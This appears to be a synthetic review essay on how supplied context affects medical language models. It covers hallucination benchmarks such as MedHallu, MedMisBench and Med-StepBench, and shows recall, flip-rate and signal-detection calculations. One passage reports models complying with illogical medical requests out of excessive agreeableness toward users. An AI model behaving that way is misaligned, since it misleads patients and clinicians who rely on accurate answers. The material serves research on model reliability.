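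One reply is that the task requires inference, not just copying. The added text is the context that comes with each PubMedQA question, which is an abstract with its conclusion removed, and that conclusion serves as the true answer. If Pandit and colleagues left that context unchanged, a model has to work out from the reported results that, for example, equal survival is evidence against classifying a cancer as early. Qwen2.5-14B also had the abstract when it wrote the false answers, so a false answer can share as many of the abstract's terms as a true one, and matching words would not be enough to tell them apart.

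This reply supports the claim that models can check a statement against a source, but it doesn't extend that claim to sources of unknown quality. Every abstract in the test was relevant and supported the answer labelled as true, so a model that trusted its context completely would not have been misled.

### Models failed these items before the test began

The other objection is that the models Pandit and colleagues tested included the three whose mistakes had helped decide which false answers to keep. Those three were bound to do badly without the abstract, which makes the abstract look more useful than it would on ordinary false answers.

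Suppose a model without the abstract rejects 60 of 100 false answers, and would give the same verdicts if asked again. With the abstract, it rejects 90% of the answers it had rejected before and 90% of those it had accepted, so recall rises by 30 points, from 60% to 90%. Now suppose the builders keep only the 40 answers the model accepted, plus 20 of the others because a different model accepted them. Without the abstract, the model rejects 20 of these 60, or 33%. With it, the model rejects 54, or 90%. The measured gain is now 57 points, although the model uses the abstract no better than before.

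The scores are compatible with such an effect. The three filter models gained 0.28 in F1 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other seven general models. That comparison is rough, because two of the other seven have only 2 or 3 billion parameters and a third, Qwen2.5-3B, rejected nearly everything. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size to the filters but wasn't one of them, gained 0.275. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so an answer that fools three will probably fool a fourth. Leaving the filter models out of the comparison therefore wouldn't remove the whole effect.

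Selection can't explain all of the improvement, though. In the invented example, it exaggerates the gain by lowering the first score, but it doesn't change the 90%. In *MedHallu*, selection affected only the false answers. The builders chose which false answer to attach to each question, but every question kept its true answer, so the filter could not have raised the overall false-alarm rate. GPT-4o's fall in false alarms from 29% to 12% must have another cause, such as the oracle context.

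The version with Gemma's false answers offers a cleaner comparison because Qwen2.5-14B neither wrote nor filtered them. The filters were GPT-4o mini and two small models. The average scores imply that Qwen's recall rose from about 55% to 82% with supplied evidence, while its false-alarm rate stayed at about 15%. Mistakes shared between the models could still have lowered the 55% figure somewhat.

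An experiment could measure the selection effect directly by scoring models on unfiltered false answers. Pandit and colleagues already had suitable material, because they generated 50 false answers per question for an analysis of meaning and kept those that failed the checks. They studied which of these answers fooled models, but did not report how much the abstract helped models catch them.

### What happens when models write the answers

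Most other medical evidence for this position comes from counting the errors models make when they answer questions using a supplied source. Answering questions is a different task from judging a statement, but it depends on some of the same reading ability.

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report one of the largest reductions. They took 100 clinical trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and had Llama 3.3 70B answer 15 questions about each, such as who could take part and what the main outcome was. The model received the trial's title alone, the full registry record, or a structured summary of that record. A judge then checked separately whether a reference database supported each answer and whether the database contradicted it. Answers that were neither supported nor contradicted were classed separately as coverage gaps.

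| Context | Supported | Contradicted | Coverage gap | Inconsistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall from 31% to 0.3% is evidence about supplied context rather than detection, because the comparison changes only what the answering model reads. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues nevertheless credit the fall to CHECK, their system for detecting hallucinations. The title condition is also a severe test, because nobody could give a trial's results from its title without remembering the trial.

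The 0.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summaries also served as the judge's reference database. An answer that repeated its summary would agree with the reference even if the summary had misreported the trial. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers, so a single misreading could pass through all three stages. People reviewed samples of the summaries and the judge's verdicts, which gives some protection against this.

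The full record gives a fairer comparison, since the answering model and the judge read different texts, but 16% of the answers in that condition fell in the coverage gap. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think many of these were true details missing from the summaries, whereas gaps in the title condition were more often inventions. Even if they are wrong, the full record still helped. If every unresolved answer from the title were correct and every unresolved answer from the full record were false, the error rate would be 31% with the title and 22% with the full record, a much smaller difference than the headline difference.

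The same paper includes a test in which GPT-4o was so accurate without a source that supplying one could have helped only a little. GPT-4o rewrote its own replies to realistic health conversations as hallucinations, keeping their structure and style, and then judged the originals and the rewrites without any reference text. Its majority verdict across five wordings of each question was right 96.2% of the time. On *MedHallu*, its balanced accuracy without the abstract was about 73%. GPT-4o may have been good at spotting its own alterations, but the rewrites also differed from the false answers in *MedHallu* because they hadn't been filtered to favour convincing ones and didn't depend on the finding of a single paper.

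This may increasingly apply to *MedHallu* as well. Pandit and colleagues tested only models released by early 2025, and AIMS now marks its version of the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It is unclear whether those models need the abstract to score that high.

### When a search program has to find the source

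Clinical guidelines are a favourable case for retrieval because the questions and the source cover the same topics. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* used questions drawn from a German guideline in oral and maxillofacial surgery and tested each model with and without retrieval from the guideline. According to an automated judge, the rate of hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval. On 20 questions about a second guideline, on jaw necrosis caused by certain bone drugs, it fell from 40% to 4%.

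Accuracy improved much less evenly, with weaker models accounting for most of the gain and strong models improving little or not at all. This fits the prediction that a source helps most when the model's own knowledge is weakest. It also shows that an answer can contain fewer unsupported details without being much more correct. An earlier comparison put a model given a guideline 34% ahead of others, but because the models themselves differed, it couldn't isolate the guideline's effect.

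Retrieval is harder when the source could be anywhere in a large collection. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions. A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 questions (46%), under a strict rule that failed any text containing incorrect or off-topic material. Mean accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions and from 67% to 75% on all 104.

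Those figures imply that accuracy on the other 56 questions rose from about 66% to 70%. Some of the text that failed the strict rule may still have been useful. But the system also broke each question into steps and reasoned about them, which could have improved the answers without the retrieved text. If so, this reasoning also produced part of the 13-point gain on the questions whose text passed the rule, and relevant evidence contributed less than 13 points.

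Retrieval improved answers in some studies and made them worse in others. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting the signs of epileptic seizures, compares two earlier experiments. Wada and colleagues found that retrieval removed every hallucination from a model's answers about the contrast agents used in radiology. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three commercial models which patients need antibiotics to prevent infection of the heart's lining. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third's about the same.

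Nobody has combined such results into a reliable average. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found that retrieval was the most widely studied remedy, with 18 studies. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and judged them too different to pool. About three quarters of the studies used public sources, alone or with others, and only 21 searched material from electronic health records. Only 17 went beyond offline tests to a clinical pilot, a prospective study or actual use.

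Few of these studies can show that the retrieved evidence improved the answers. Only 47 measured the quality of the retrieved text separately from that of the answer, and 116 never checked whether the text supported what the model wrote. In those 116, the model could have answered correctly from memory even if the retrieved text was irrelevant. Of the 41 studies that used language models as judges, only 15 reported any measure against bias in the judging.

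Zhao and colleagues also looked for studies that tested how a system handles conflicting or contradictory evidence. They found nine.

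## The case that models adopt whatever the context says

A model given the abstracts in *MedHallu* could have done well just by treating whatever it read as true. According to a second position on supplied context, models do something close to this. In its strongest form, the position is that one false sentence can make a model reverse a medical judgement it gets right without that sentence.

If models adopt whatever the context says, false text should lower accuracy roughly as much as true text raises it. A model that reads a false argument for option C should also switch to option C, whereas a model that is merely distracted should spread its errors over all the wrong options. The rate at which models choose the option the false text supports therefore tests this position more directly than a fall in accuracy does.

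### Web pages in the prompt

Zuccon and Koopman (2023), in *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, ran an early test with real web pages. They took 100 questions from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Each question was about whether a treatment works, such as apple cider vinegar for ear infections. ChatGPT answered 80% of them correctly on its own. For 35 questions, TREC also had web pages labelled as recommending the treatment or advising against it. When they added one of these pages to the prompt, testing up to three of each kind per question, accuracy was only 63%. The prompt told ChatGPT to weigh the page along with its own knowledge.

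The 80% and the 63% cover different sets of questions, but a breakdown of the errors suggests that most of the drop is real. About half of the errors with a page, or 18 to 19 per 100 prompts, were on questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly without one, and adding a page rarely corrected a wrong answer. The 63% also averages over inaccurate pages and accurate ones, such as those that recommend an effective treatment, so the inaccurate pages alone probably lowered accuracy more than the average suggests.

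The rarity of corrections fits the position less well, because if ChatGPT had adopted whatever it read, the accurate pages should have corrected its wrong answers. But the test included few wrong answers to correct. At most 210 prompts had a page, and perhaps 40 of those started from a wrong answer. Zuccon and Koopman also ran each prompt only once, and ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed without any page.

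### An invented detail in a patient's case

In 2025 a team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of language models in *Communications Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, each fictional patient case contained one fabricated term, such as a made-up disease, symptom or test. The models reviewed the cases twice, the second time with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

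*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports a test of six models on 300 physician-designed cases containing invented details. Without a cautionary prompt, the models treated the invented details as real in 50% to 82.7% of cases, often confidently explaining a condition that doesn't exist. A reply passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail or left it out. The cautionary prompt lowered the mean error rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. One of the senior researchers described this as cutting the errors nearly in half, which is fair for GPT-4o, but the mean fell by only a third. Reducing the randomness of the models' output made little difference.

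These results show that models readily build on a false detail, but not that context overrode information learned in training. Training provides no facts about a disease that doesn't exist, and a model may treat an unfamiliar name as a rare condition. Every case also contained a fabrication, so the results don't show whether the caution led models to treat real but obscure terms as suspect too.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. A mitigation prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore avoid most of these errors but usually didn't unless prompted to, like the models that Ahn and colleagues tested on faulty questions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a much larger study by the same school and its collaborators, which found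 that models also repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes.

### How *MedMisBench* sets a false sentence against a correct answer

An experiment can show that context overturns a model's knowledge only if it first establishes that the model has that knowledge. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *MedMisBench*. They collected 25,726 questions from five existing sets, which cover medical exams, expert-level reasoning, stages of a patient's care (in Chinese) and very hard academic problems. They then used a language model to match questions to one of five kinds of false claim, keeping a question only if that kind of claim could plausibly support every wrong option. This left 10,932 questions.

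For each of these, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one sentence per answer option. The sentence for the right option is true, and each of the others falsely supports a different wrong option. This produced 48,889 pairs of a wrong option and a misleading sentence. The table shows the five kinds of claim, with examples paraphrased from the benchmark and the mean flip rate when a model read one such sentence.

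| Kind of claim | What the sentence does | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception poisoning | Invents a contraindication or exception | The mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| Threshold corruption | Shifts or invents a numerical cut-off | Metoprolol is right for a heart attack whenever systolic pressure stays above 90 | 60.9% |
| Relationship inversion | Reverses a direction or an order | The antibiotic must come before the scan that confirms the infection | 53.4% |
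| Cue remapping | Reinterprets a real finding to fit the wrong option | Fever, flank pain and blood in the urine mean a kidney infection | 50.4% |
| Spurious anchoring | Draws attention to an irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid points to herpes of the cornea | 20.9% |

Each question also presents the claim in one of three ways, chosen at random. A neutral sentence states the claim as fact without a source. A patient sentence presents it as something the patient or a relative believes. An authority sentence attributes it to a guideline, a discharge note, a hospital protocol or a senior doctor.

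Every model first answered the original question (the no-context condition), then answered two versions of it with added context. The focused version adds a single false sentence that supports one wrong option. The all-option version adds a true sentence for the right option and a false sentence for each wrong one.

### Most flips go where the sentence points

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 11 configurations in total. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% when one false sentence was added, and the mean flip rate was 51.5%. The direction of the errors fits the position well, because 45.4% of the initially correct answers moved to the option that the false sentence supported, which accounts for nearly nine in ten flips. If the sentence had only confused the models, about a third of the flips would have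 gone to that option on a question with three wrong options.

| Model | Correct on original | Correct with one false sentence | Flip rate | Flips to endorsed option | Flip rate, all-option version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 36.9% | 6.1% |
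| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Mean of all 11 configurations | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 45.4% | 18.7% |

Greater medical knowledge didn't protect models from flipping. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions but also one of the highest flip rates. Zhou and colleagues tried longer deliberation, warnings and web search, but none reliably prevented flips.

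Some of the flips have nothing to do with what the sentence claims. Qwen kept about 35% of its correct answers after reading the false sentence. If its other answers had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been 16%, but it was 27% because about a fifth of its wrong answers became right. An argument for a wrong option is unlikely to have led it to the right answer, so many of Qwen's answers were probably already unstable. Running the original questions twice would have shown how many answers change without any new text. This problem affects the commercial models less. Across their eight configurations, the mean flip rate was 47%, and 44% of initially correct answers changed to the endorsed option.

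### A bare assertion works better than an argument

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) reran 8,627 of the questions on three models and added a simpler kind of context, a sentence that asserts which option is correct without giving a clinical reason. They presented each question alone, with a false or true clinical claim, and with a false or true bare assertion.

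All three models adopted the false assertion more often than the false clinical claim. The assertion contains no argument, so the models can't have been persuaded by one. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 adopted the assertion 73% of the time and the claim 63% of the time. The rates were 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, and 49% and 21% for GPT-5.4.

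The versions with true sentences show whether true text helps as much as false text harms. The DeepSeek model answered 47% of the questions correctly without added text, 13% with a false assertion and more than 88% with a true one. It lost 34 of a possible 47 points to the false assertion and gained at least 41 of a possible 53 from the true one, close to what we would expect if models adopt whatever the context says. GPT-5.4 fits less well because, although its uptake of true sentences was also above 88%, it resisted the false assertion about half the time and the false clinical claim about four times in five.

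GPT-5.4 chose the endorsed option on 21% of the questions, whereas the results Zhou and colleagues published in the original study for the same three question sets imply a rate of at least 28%. The prompts or the choice of wrong options may have differed. Either way, the direction of the effect seems better established than its size.

### When the added sentences disagree

A model that reads one sentence for each option can't adopt all of them. In the all-option version, the mean flip rate was 18.7%, but accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. The models lost about 12 points on questions they had originally answered correctly and gained about 11 on questions they had originally got wrong, presumably because one of the added sentences supported the right answer.

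The claim that models adopt whatever the context says is weaker when the context also includes a true sentence. GPT-5.4 gave up 36.1% of its correct answers when it read only a false sentence, but 4.2% in the all-option version, where it read a true sentence and several false ones. Its accuracy in that version was 85.0%, higher than on the original questions. When the context contains both true and false sentences, the stronger models can usually pick out the true one. They may have relied on medical knowledge, but they may also have used differences in style, because Gemini 3 Flash applied the chosen kind of error to every wrong option and wrote an ordinary statement for the right one.

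The weaker models did worse. MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine, lost 52.0% of its correct answers even though the input included a sentence supporting them. For a model like this, a second source that contradicts the first gives limited protection.

### The claimed source makes a large difference

Models adopted claims from some sources much more readily than from others. With one false sentence, the mean flip rate was 69.5% for authority sentences and 65.2% for neutral ones, but only 18.5% for patient sentences. About a third of the questions had a patient sentence, which pulled the overall rate down to 51.5%.

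Differences between the questions don't explain the gap. On a subset of 600, Zhou and colleagues rotated the sources, so that a claim first attributed to a patient was now attributed to an authority or to no source. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate was 13.6% before the rotation and 15.7% after it for patient sentences, and 84.8% and 87.8% for authority sentences. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that bare assertions also had less effect when attributed to a patient. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the endorsed option by 71 points, a neutral one by 53, and one attributed to a patient by 4.

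The grammar of the sentences could account for some of this. "The patient believes that the blister caused the infection" can be true even if the blister had nothing to do with it, so a model could accept the sentence and still reject the claim. But a sentence beginning "The protocol says" also reports a source's claim, and models usually accepted that claim. They seem to respond to who is speaking as well as to what the sentence states, which would mean they don't adopt whatever the context says.

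The small effect of patient sentences may not carry over to conversations with patients. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* attributes models' compliance with illogical medical requests to their being too agreeable towards the user. The examples of patient sentences in *MedMisBench* are in the third person, so a model can reject the claim without contradicting the person it is answering. A patient who types the same belief as part of a question might influence the model more.

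Neutral sentences sometimes sway models more than authority sentences do. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at medium reasoning, flipped more often after neutral sentences (55.1% and 58.2%) than after authority sentences (47.1% and 49.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped more often after authority sentences.

The ranking of the five kinds of claim is less certain than the effect of provenance. Each kind suits only certain questions, so exception poisoning appears with treatment questions and never with basic science. The rotation didn't address this. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that the kind of claim had no effect comparable to that of provenance, and noted that differences between kinds were confounded with differences in provenance.

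### How dangerous were the wrong answers?

Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review a sample of replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panel completed 89 of the 100 planned reviews. In 34 of them (38.2%, 95% confidence interval 28.8% to 48.6%), the reply was wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm if someone had acted on it. Another 41 replies were wrong but carried a low or moderate risk.

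The 38.2% is a share of the sampled replies, which were wrong more often than replies overall. In the sample, 75 replies (84%) were wrong, compared with about 57% of the same three configurations' replies to all questions with one false sentence. If wrong answers outside the sample were equally severe, about 26% of all replies would fall into the most dangerous group.

That estimate still depends on how the panel's ratings are combined. Two people reviewed 64 of the replies, and where they disagreed, Zhou and colleagues used the more cautious rating. If both reviewers must independently put a reply in the most dangerous group for it to count, the 38.2% falls to 20.2%. The reviewers gave the same harm score in 62.5% of cases. They did not rate any replies to the original questions, which the three configurations got wrong about a fifth of the time, so there is no baseline for how much harm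 the configurations' ordinary mistakes would cause.

### Did the false sentence change the right answer?

According to one of the authority sentences, the hospital's infection-control protocol treats fever, flank pain and blood in the urine as a kidney infection. A doctor at that hospital might have good reason to follow the protocol, even if an exam's answer key lists a different diagnosis. If an added sentence makes the endorsed option defensible, a model that switches to it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

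The panel checked for this in the same sample. They found that the original answer was still the best one in 84.3% of the items, and that the added sentence was clearly false or clearly irrelevant in 73.0%. These figures put a rough limit on how much of the effect flawed items could explain. Suppose that the answer changed in 15.7% of all items and that models flipped on every one of them. The flip rate on the remaining items would be

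(51.5 − 15.7) / 84.3 = 42%.

Under the stricter requirement that the sentence be clearly false or irrelevant, the same calculation gives (51.5 − 27.0) / 73.0, or 34%. Flawed items could therefore have inflated the flip rate considerably, but they can't account for all of it. The limit assumes that the 89 sampled items represent the whole benchmark, but the sample left out the Chinese questions because some reviewers couldn't read them.

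Zhou and colleagues respond that among the 65 items with a clear falsehood, 44.6% of replies fell in the most dangerous group, a higher share than in the full sample. Ambiguous items therefore didn't produce the harm result. They could still have affected the flip rate, however, because reviewers may find it easier to call a reply dangerous when it repeats an obvious falsehood.

### Does the artificial text exaggerate the effect?

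Gemini 3 Flash wrote every false sentence under instructions to push the reader towards a particular wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same family, had one of the highest flip rates, so models may be especially susceptible to text written by a closely related model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 write new sentences for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate barely changed, at 63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% with the new ones. Qwen's was 61.3% and 61.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 35.0% to 40.6%. Gemini's susceptibility therefore doesn't depend on a Gemini model having written the text. GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions as the Gemini model that wrote the originals, so this comparison can't rule out the effect of a style common to all model-written falsehoods. That style is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the bare assertions,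 which Linzmayer and Elhadad produced from fixed templates without any invented medicine, had a stronger effect.

Despite these replies, the text is still targeted at a particular answer. In the focused version, the only added sentence is false and argues directly for one of the listed options. A search program would return passages for other reasons, and many of them would be accurate or irrelevant. The 51.5% flip rate measures how often answers flip when a relevant false claim is the only text added. The benchmark wasn't built to measure how often that situation arises in a clinic.

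### Models rarely use the chance to object

*MedMisBench* makes a model choose one of the listed options. A doctor who noticed that a protocol contradicted the patient's symptoms could say so and ask where it came from, but none of the options allows that. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice doesn't fully simulate clinical use.

Another experiment gave models more freedom in how they answered. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment raises, lowers or doesn't change some outcome, along with the reports of the clinical trials needed to answer them. GPT-5 mini replaced the treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, and left the rest unchanged. Nine models then answered the questions and could choose "uncertain". In a second version,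 they replied in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into the same categories.

Models were often uncertain about the altered treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported. In one reply, the model planned to compare the results of the usual care group with those of the "ladder" group. Even when told to be sceptical, every model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for altered treatments than for real ones. Free replies didn't bring out more doubt, and without the trial reports, models expressed uncertainty less often in their own words than in the multiple-choice version.

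These results weaken the objection about multiple choice, but they don't show that the models believed ladders are a medical treatment. The questions ask what follows from the given studies, so reporting the studies' result is a reasonable way to answer. The models' failure was that they seldom added that the studies made no sense. Of those that noticed something odd, one pointed out that cocaine wouldn't be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability, while another guessed that "SIM card" might mean some kind of flat, absorbable material.

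An added sentence can also influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the reply. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether replies to 1,153 of the *MedMisBench* questions referred to the added sentence. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of replies didn't mention a false bare assertion, and in most of those the model had chosen the option the assertion supported. A clinician reading such a reply would see no sign of a conflict.

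None of these experiments tested whether a model would identify the false sentence as false when asked about it directly. GPT-5.4 might use a made-up threshold to choose a treatment but still reject it when asked whether it is true. *MedMisBench* could be used to test this because each question comes with one true sentence and several false ones about the same case. Asking a model to judge each sentence separately would measure recall and false alarms, which cannot be calculated from a flip rate.

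## The case that context changes how often models say "false", not how well they tell

Added text can change a model's recall without changing how well the model separates true statements from false ones. If a model accepts a statement that the healthy kidney has a lesion after reading another patient's cancer report, it may have taken the lesion from that report. But a report that describes many tumours could also make the model more likely to accept any statement about a lesion, true or false.

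A third position holds that supplied context mostly changes how often a model labels statements false, not how well it tells false statements from true ones. If so, recall and the false-alarm rate should rise or fall together. A useful source should instead raise recall without raising false alarms, as the abstracts in *MedHallu* did for GPT-4o. If the model simply adopts the source's claims, it should become more likely to accept statements the source supports and less likely to accept those it contradicts. A test that contains only false statements can't distinguish these possibilities.

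### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, a judge has some amount of doubt about each statement and says "false" when that doubt exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. False statements tend to raise more doubt than true ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, gives the usual estimates. With R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, they are

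d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(R) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is d′, which is 0 for a judge who guesses. The threshold is c, and a negative value means that the judge rejects readily. Both formulas assume that the doubts about true and false statements have the same bell-shaped spread.

The invented model from earlier, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, has a d′ of 1.37. The table shows the effect of moving only its threshold.

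| Doubt needed to reject | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 60% | 13% | 69% | 73% | 1.37 | 0.43 |
| Some (the original model) | 80% | 30% | 76% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Little | 95% | 61% | 74% | 67% | 1.37 | −0.96 |

If an added sentence moved the model from the top row to the middle one, recall would rise by 20 points and F1 by 7, although the model would be no better at telling true from false. Balanced accuracy changes less between those two rows, but it falls by 8 points in the bottom row, so it isn't a pure measure of sensitivity either.

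A badly placed threshold can also hide good sensitivity. In a pilot test in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model recognised more than 16% of the AI messages, even though Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written them. Opus nearly always answered "human", yet its confidence ratings ranked the AI messages above the human ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt.

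### The score for always saying "false"

If a share p of the statements are false and a model rejects all of them, its recall is 1 and its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

or 0.667 when half the statements are false. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a detector with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Their working also covers a detector that flags a random share q of the items, for which the expected F1 is 2pq / (p + q). On balanced data, a model that rejects half of the statements at random scores 0.50, one that rejects three quarters scores 0.60, and one that rejects all of them scores 0.667. Context that only made an ignorant model more suspicious could thus raise F1 by up to 17 points.

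F1 favours a low threshold even for a model that can partly distinguish true statements from false ones. Lipton and colleagues showed that if a model's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by flagging every item whose probability exceeds half of the best achievable F1. If that best score is 0.70, the model should flag every statement with more than a 35% probability of being false. Whether a hospital would want this depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, which F1 doesn't measure.

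### The four steps of *Med-StepBench*

*Med-StepBench*, the source of the kidney example, is the most direct medical test of this position. Nguyen and colleagues collected 12,500 whole-body PET/CT studies of cancer patients, with their radiology reports, from one hospital. They split the reading of a scan into four steps and used clinicians' annotations to write true statements for each. They then falsified the statements in a different way at each step.

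| Step | Subject of the statement | How it is made false | Image-statement pairs | False : true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anatomical mapping | Whether an organ appears in the image | Names an organ from another region, such as kidneys in a view of the head and neck | 981,250 | 111 : 46 |
| 2. Lesion identification | Whether and where there is an abnormality | Claims a different abnormality in the same or a nearby region, or denies a documented one | 14,751 | 2 : 1 |
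| 3. Feature characterization | A lesion's size, tracer uptake and other details | Replaces the reported detail with a very different one | 9,834 | 1 : 1 |
| 4. Diagnostic synthesis | The disease | Names an entirely different disease that the images don't support | 6,012 | 1 : 1 |

Of the 1,011,847 pairs, 97% belong to the anatomy step, and less than 2% cover the difficult judgments about what a lesion looks like and what disease it indicates. The statements are in Vietnamese and English. GPT-4o produced the English translation, and physicians checked it. Some models take flat slices as input, and others process the scan as a volume.

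From the lesion step onwards, Nguyen and colleagues could give the model the true statement from the previous step, so a model judging a diagnosis might first read a correct description of the lesion's tracer uptake. Their external material included passages retrieved from medical documents and other patients' cases. The results combine the two, so the effect of other patients' cases alone is unknown. In a separate experiment, they attached a rationale written by a clinician or a language model.

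Supplying the previous step and the external material changed most models' F1 only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that this context mainly redistributed errors, and that the gains at the diagnosis step came largely from models rejecting more statements, both true and false. They didn't publish false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them.

### Recovering the false alarms

Of all the statements in a test, a share R·p are false ones that the model rejects, and a share F·(1 − p) are true ones that it rejects. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

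P = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p)).

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

F = R·p(1 − P) / (P(1 − p)).

At the diagnosis step, true and false statements are equally common in the dataset, so the terms in p cancel and leave the formula used for *MedHallu*. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.58, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.58 × 0.36 / 0.64, or 33%. With the previous step and the external material, its precision was 0.57 and its recall was 0.77, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.77 × 0.43 / 0.57, or 58%.

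The added context raised recall by 19 points and F1 from 0.61 to 0.65. But the false alarm rate also rose by 25 points, and balanced accuracy fell from about 63% to just under 60%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while the response criterion (c) moved from 0.12 to −0.47, toward answering "false". The model called about 45% of all statements false without context and 68% with it. Its F1 of 0.65 with context is slightly below the 0.667 it would have scored by calling every statement false.

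The next table gives the same calculation for each kind of context. Qwen3-VL-4B is a small open model from Alibaba.

| Model | Added context | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 0.64 | 58% | 0.61 | 33% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Previous step | 0.62 | 63% | 0.63 | 39% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | External | 0.60 | 72% | 0.65 | 48% | 62% |
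| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both | 0.57 | 77% | 0.65 | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 0.62 | 65% | 0.63 | 40% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Previous step | 0.63 | 83% | 0.72 | 49% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | External | 0.55 | 50% | 0.52 | 41% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Both | 0.55 | 88% | 0.67 | 72% | 58% |

Gemini's results fit this position well, since each addition made it reject more true and false statements alike and none improved its balanced accuracy. Qwen's results fit less well. With the previous step alone, it caught 18 more of every 100 false diagnoses and wrongly rejected only 9 more of every 100 true ones, so the correct description of the lesion seems to have helped it judge the diagnosis. With the external material alone, its recall fell by 15 points and its false alarms were nearly unchanged, so it seems to have become worse at telling true from false. It showed Gemini's pattern of many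 more rejections and lower balanced accuracy only when it had both.

Recall on the English diagnoses rose for all eight models that Nguyen and colleagues tested with both kinds of context. The F1 scores imply that balanced accuracy rose for four models and fell for the other four, including GPT-4o. The share of false diagnoses that GPT-4o caught rose from 65% to 78%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 18% to 39%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall rose by 5 points while false alarms stayed at about 25%, a small improvement of the kind a useful source should produce.

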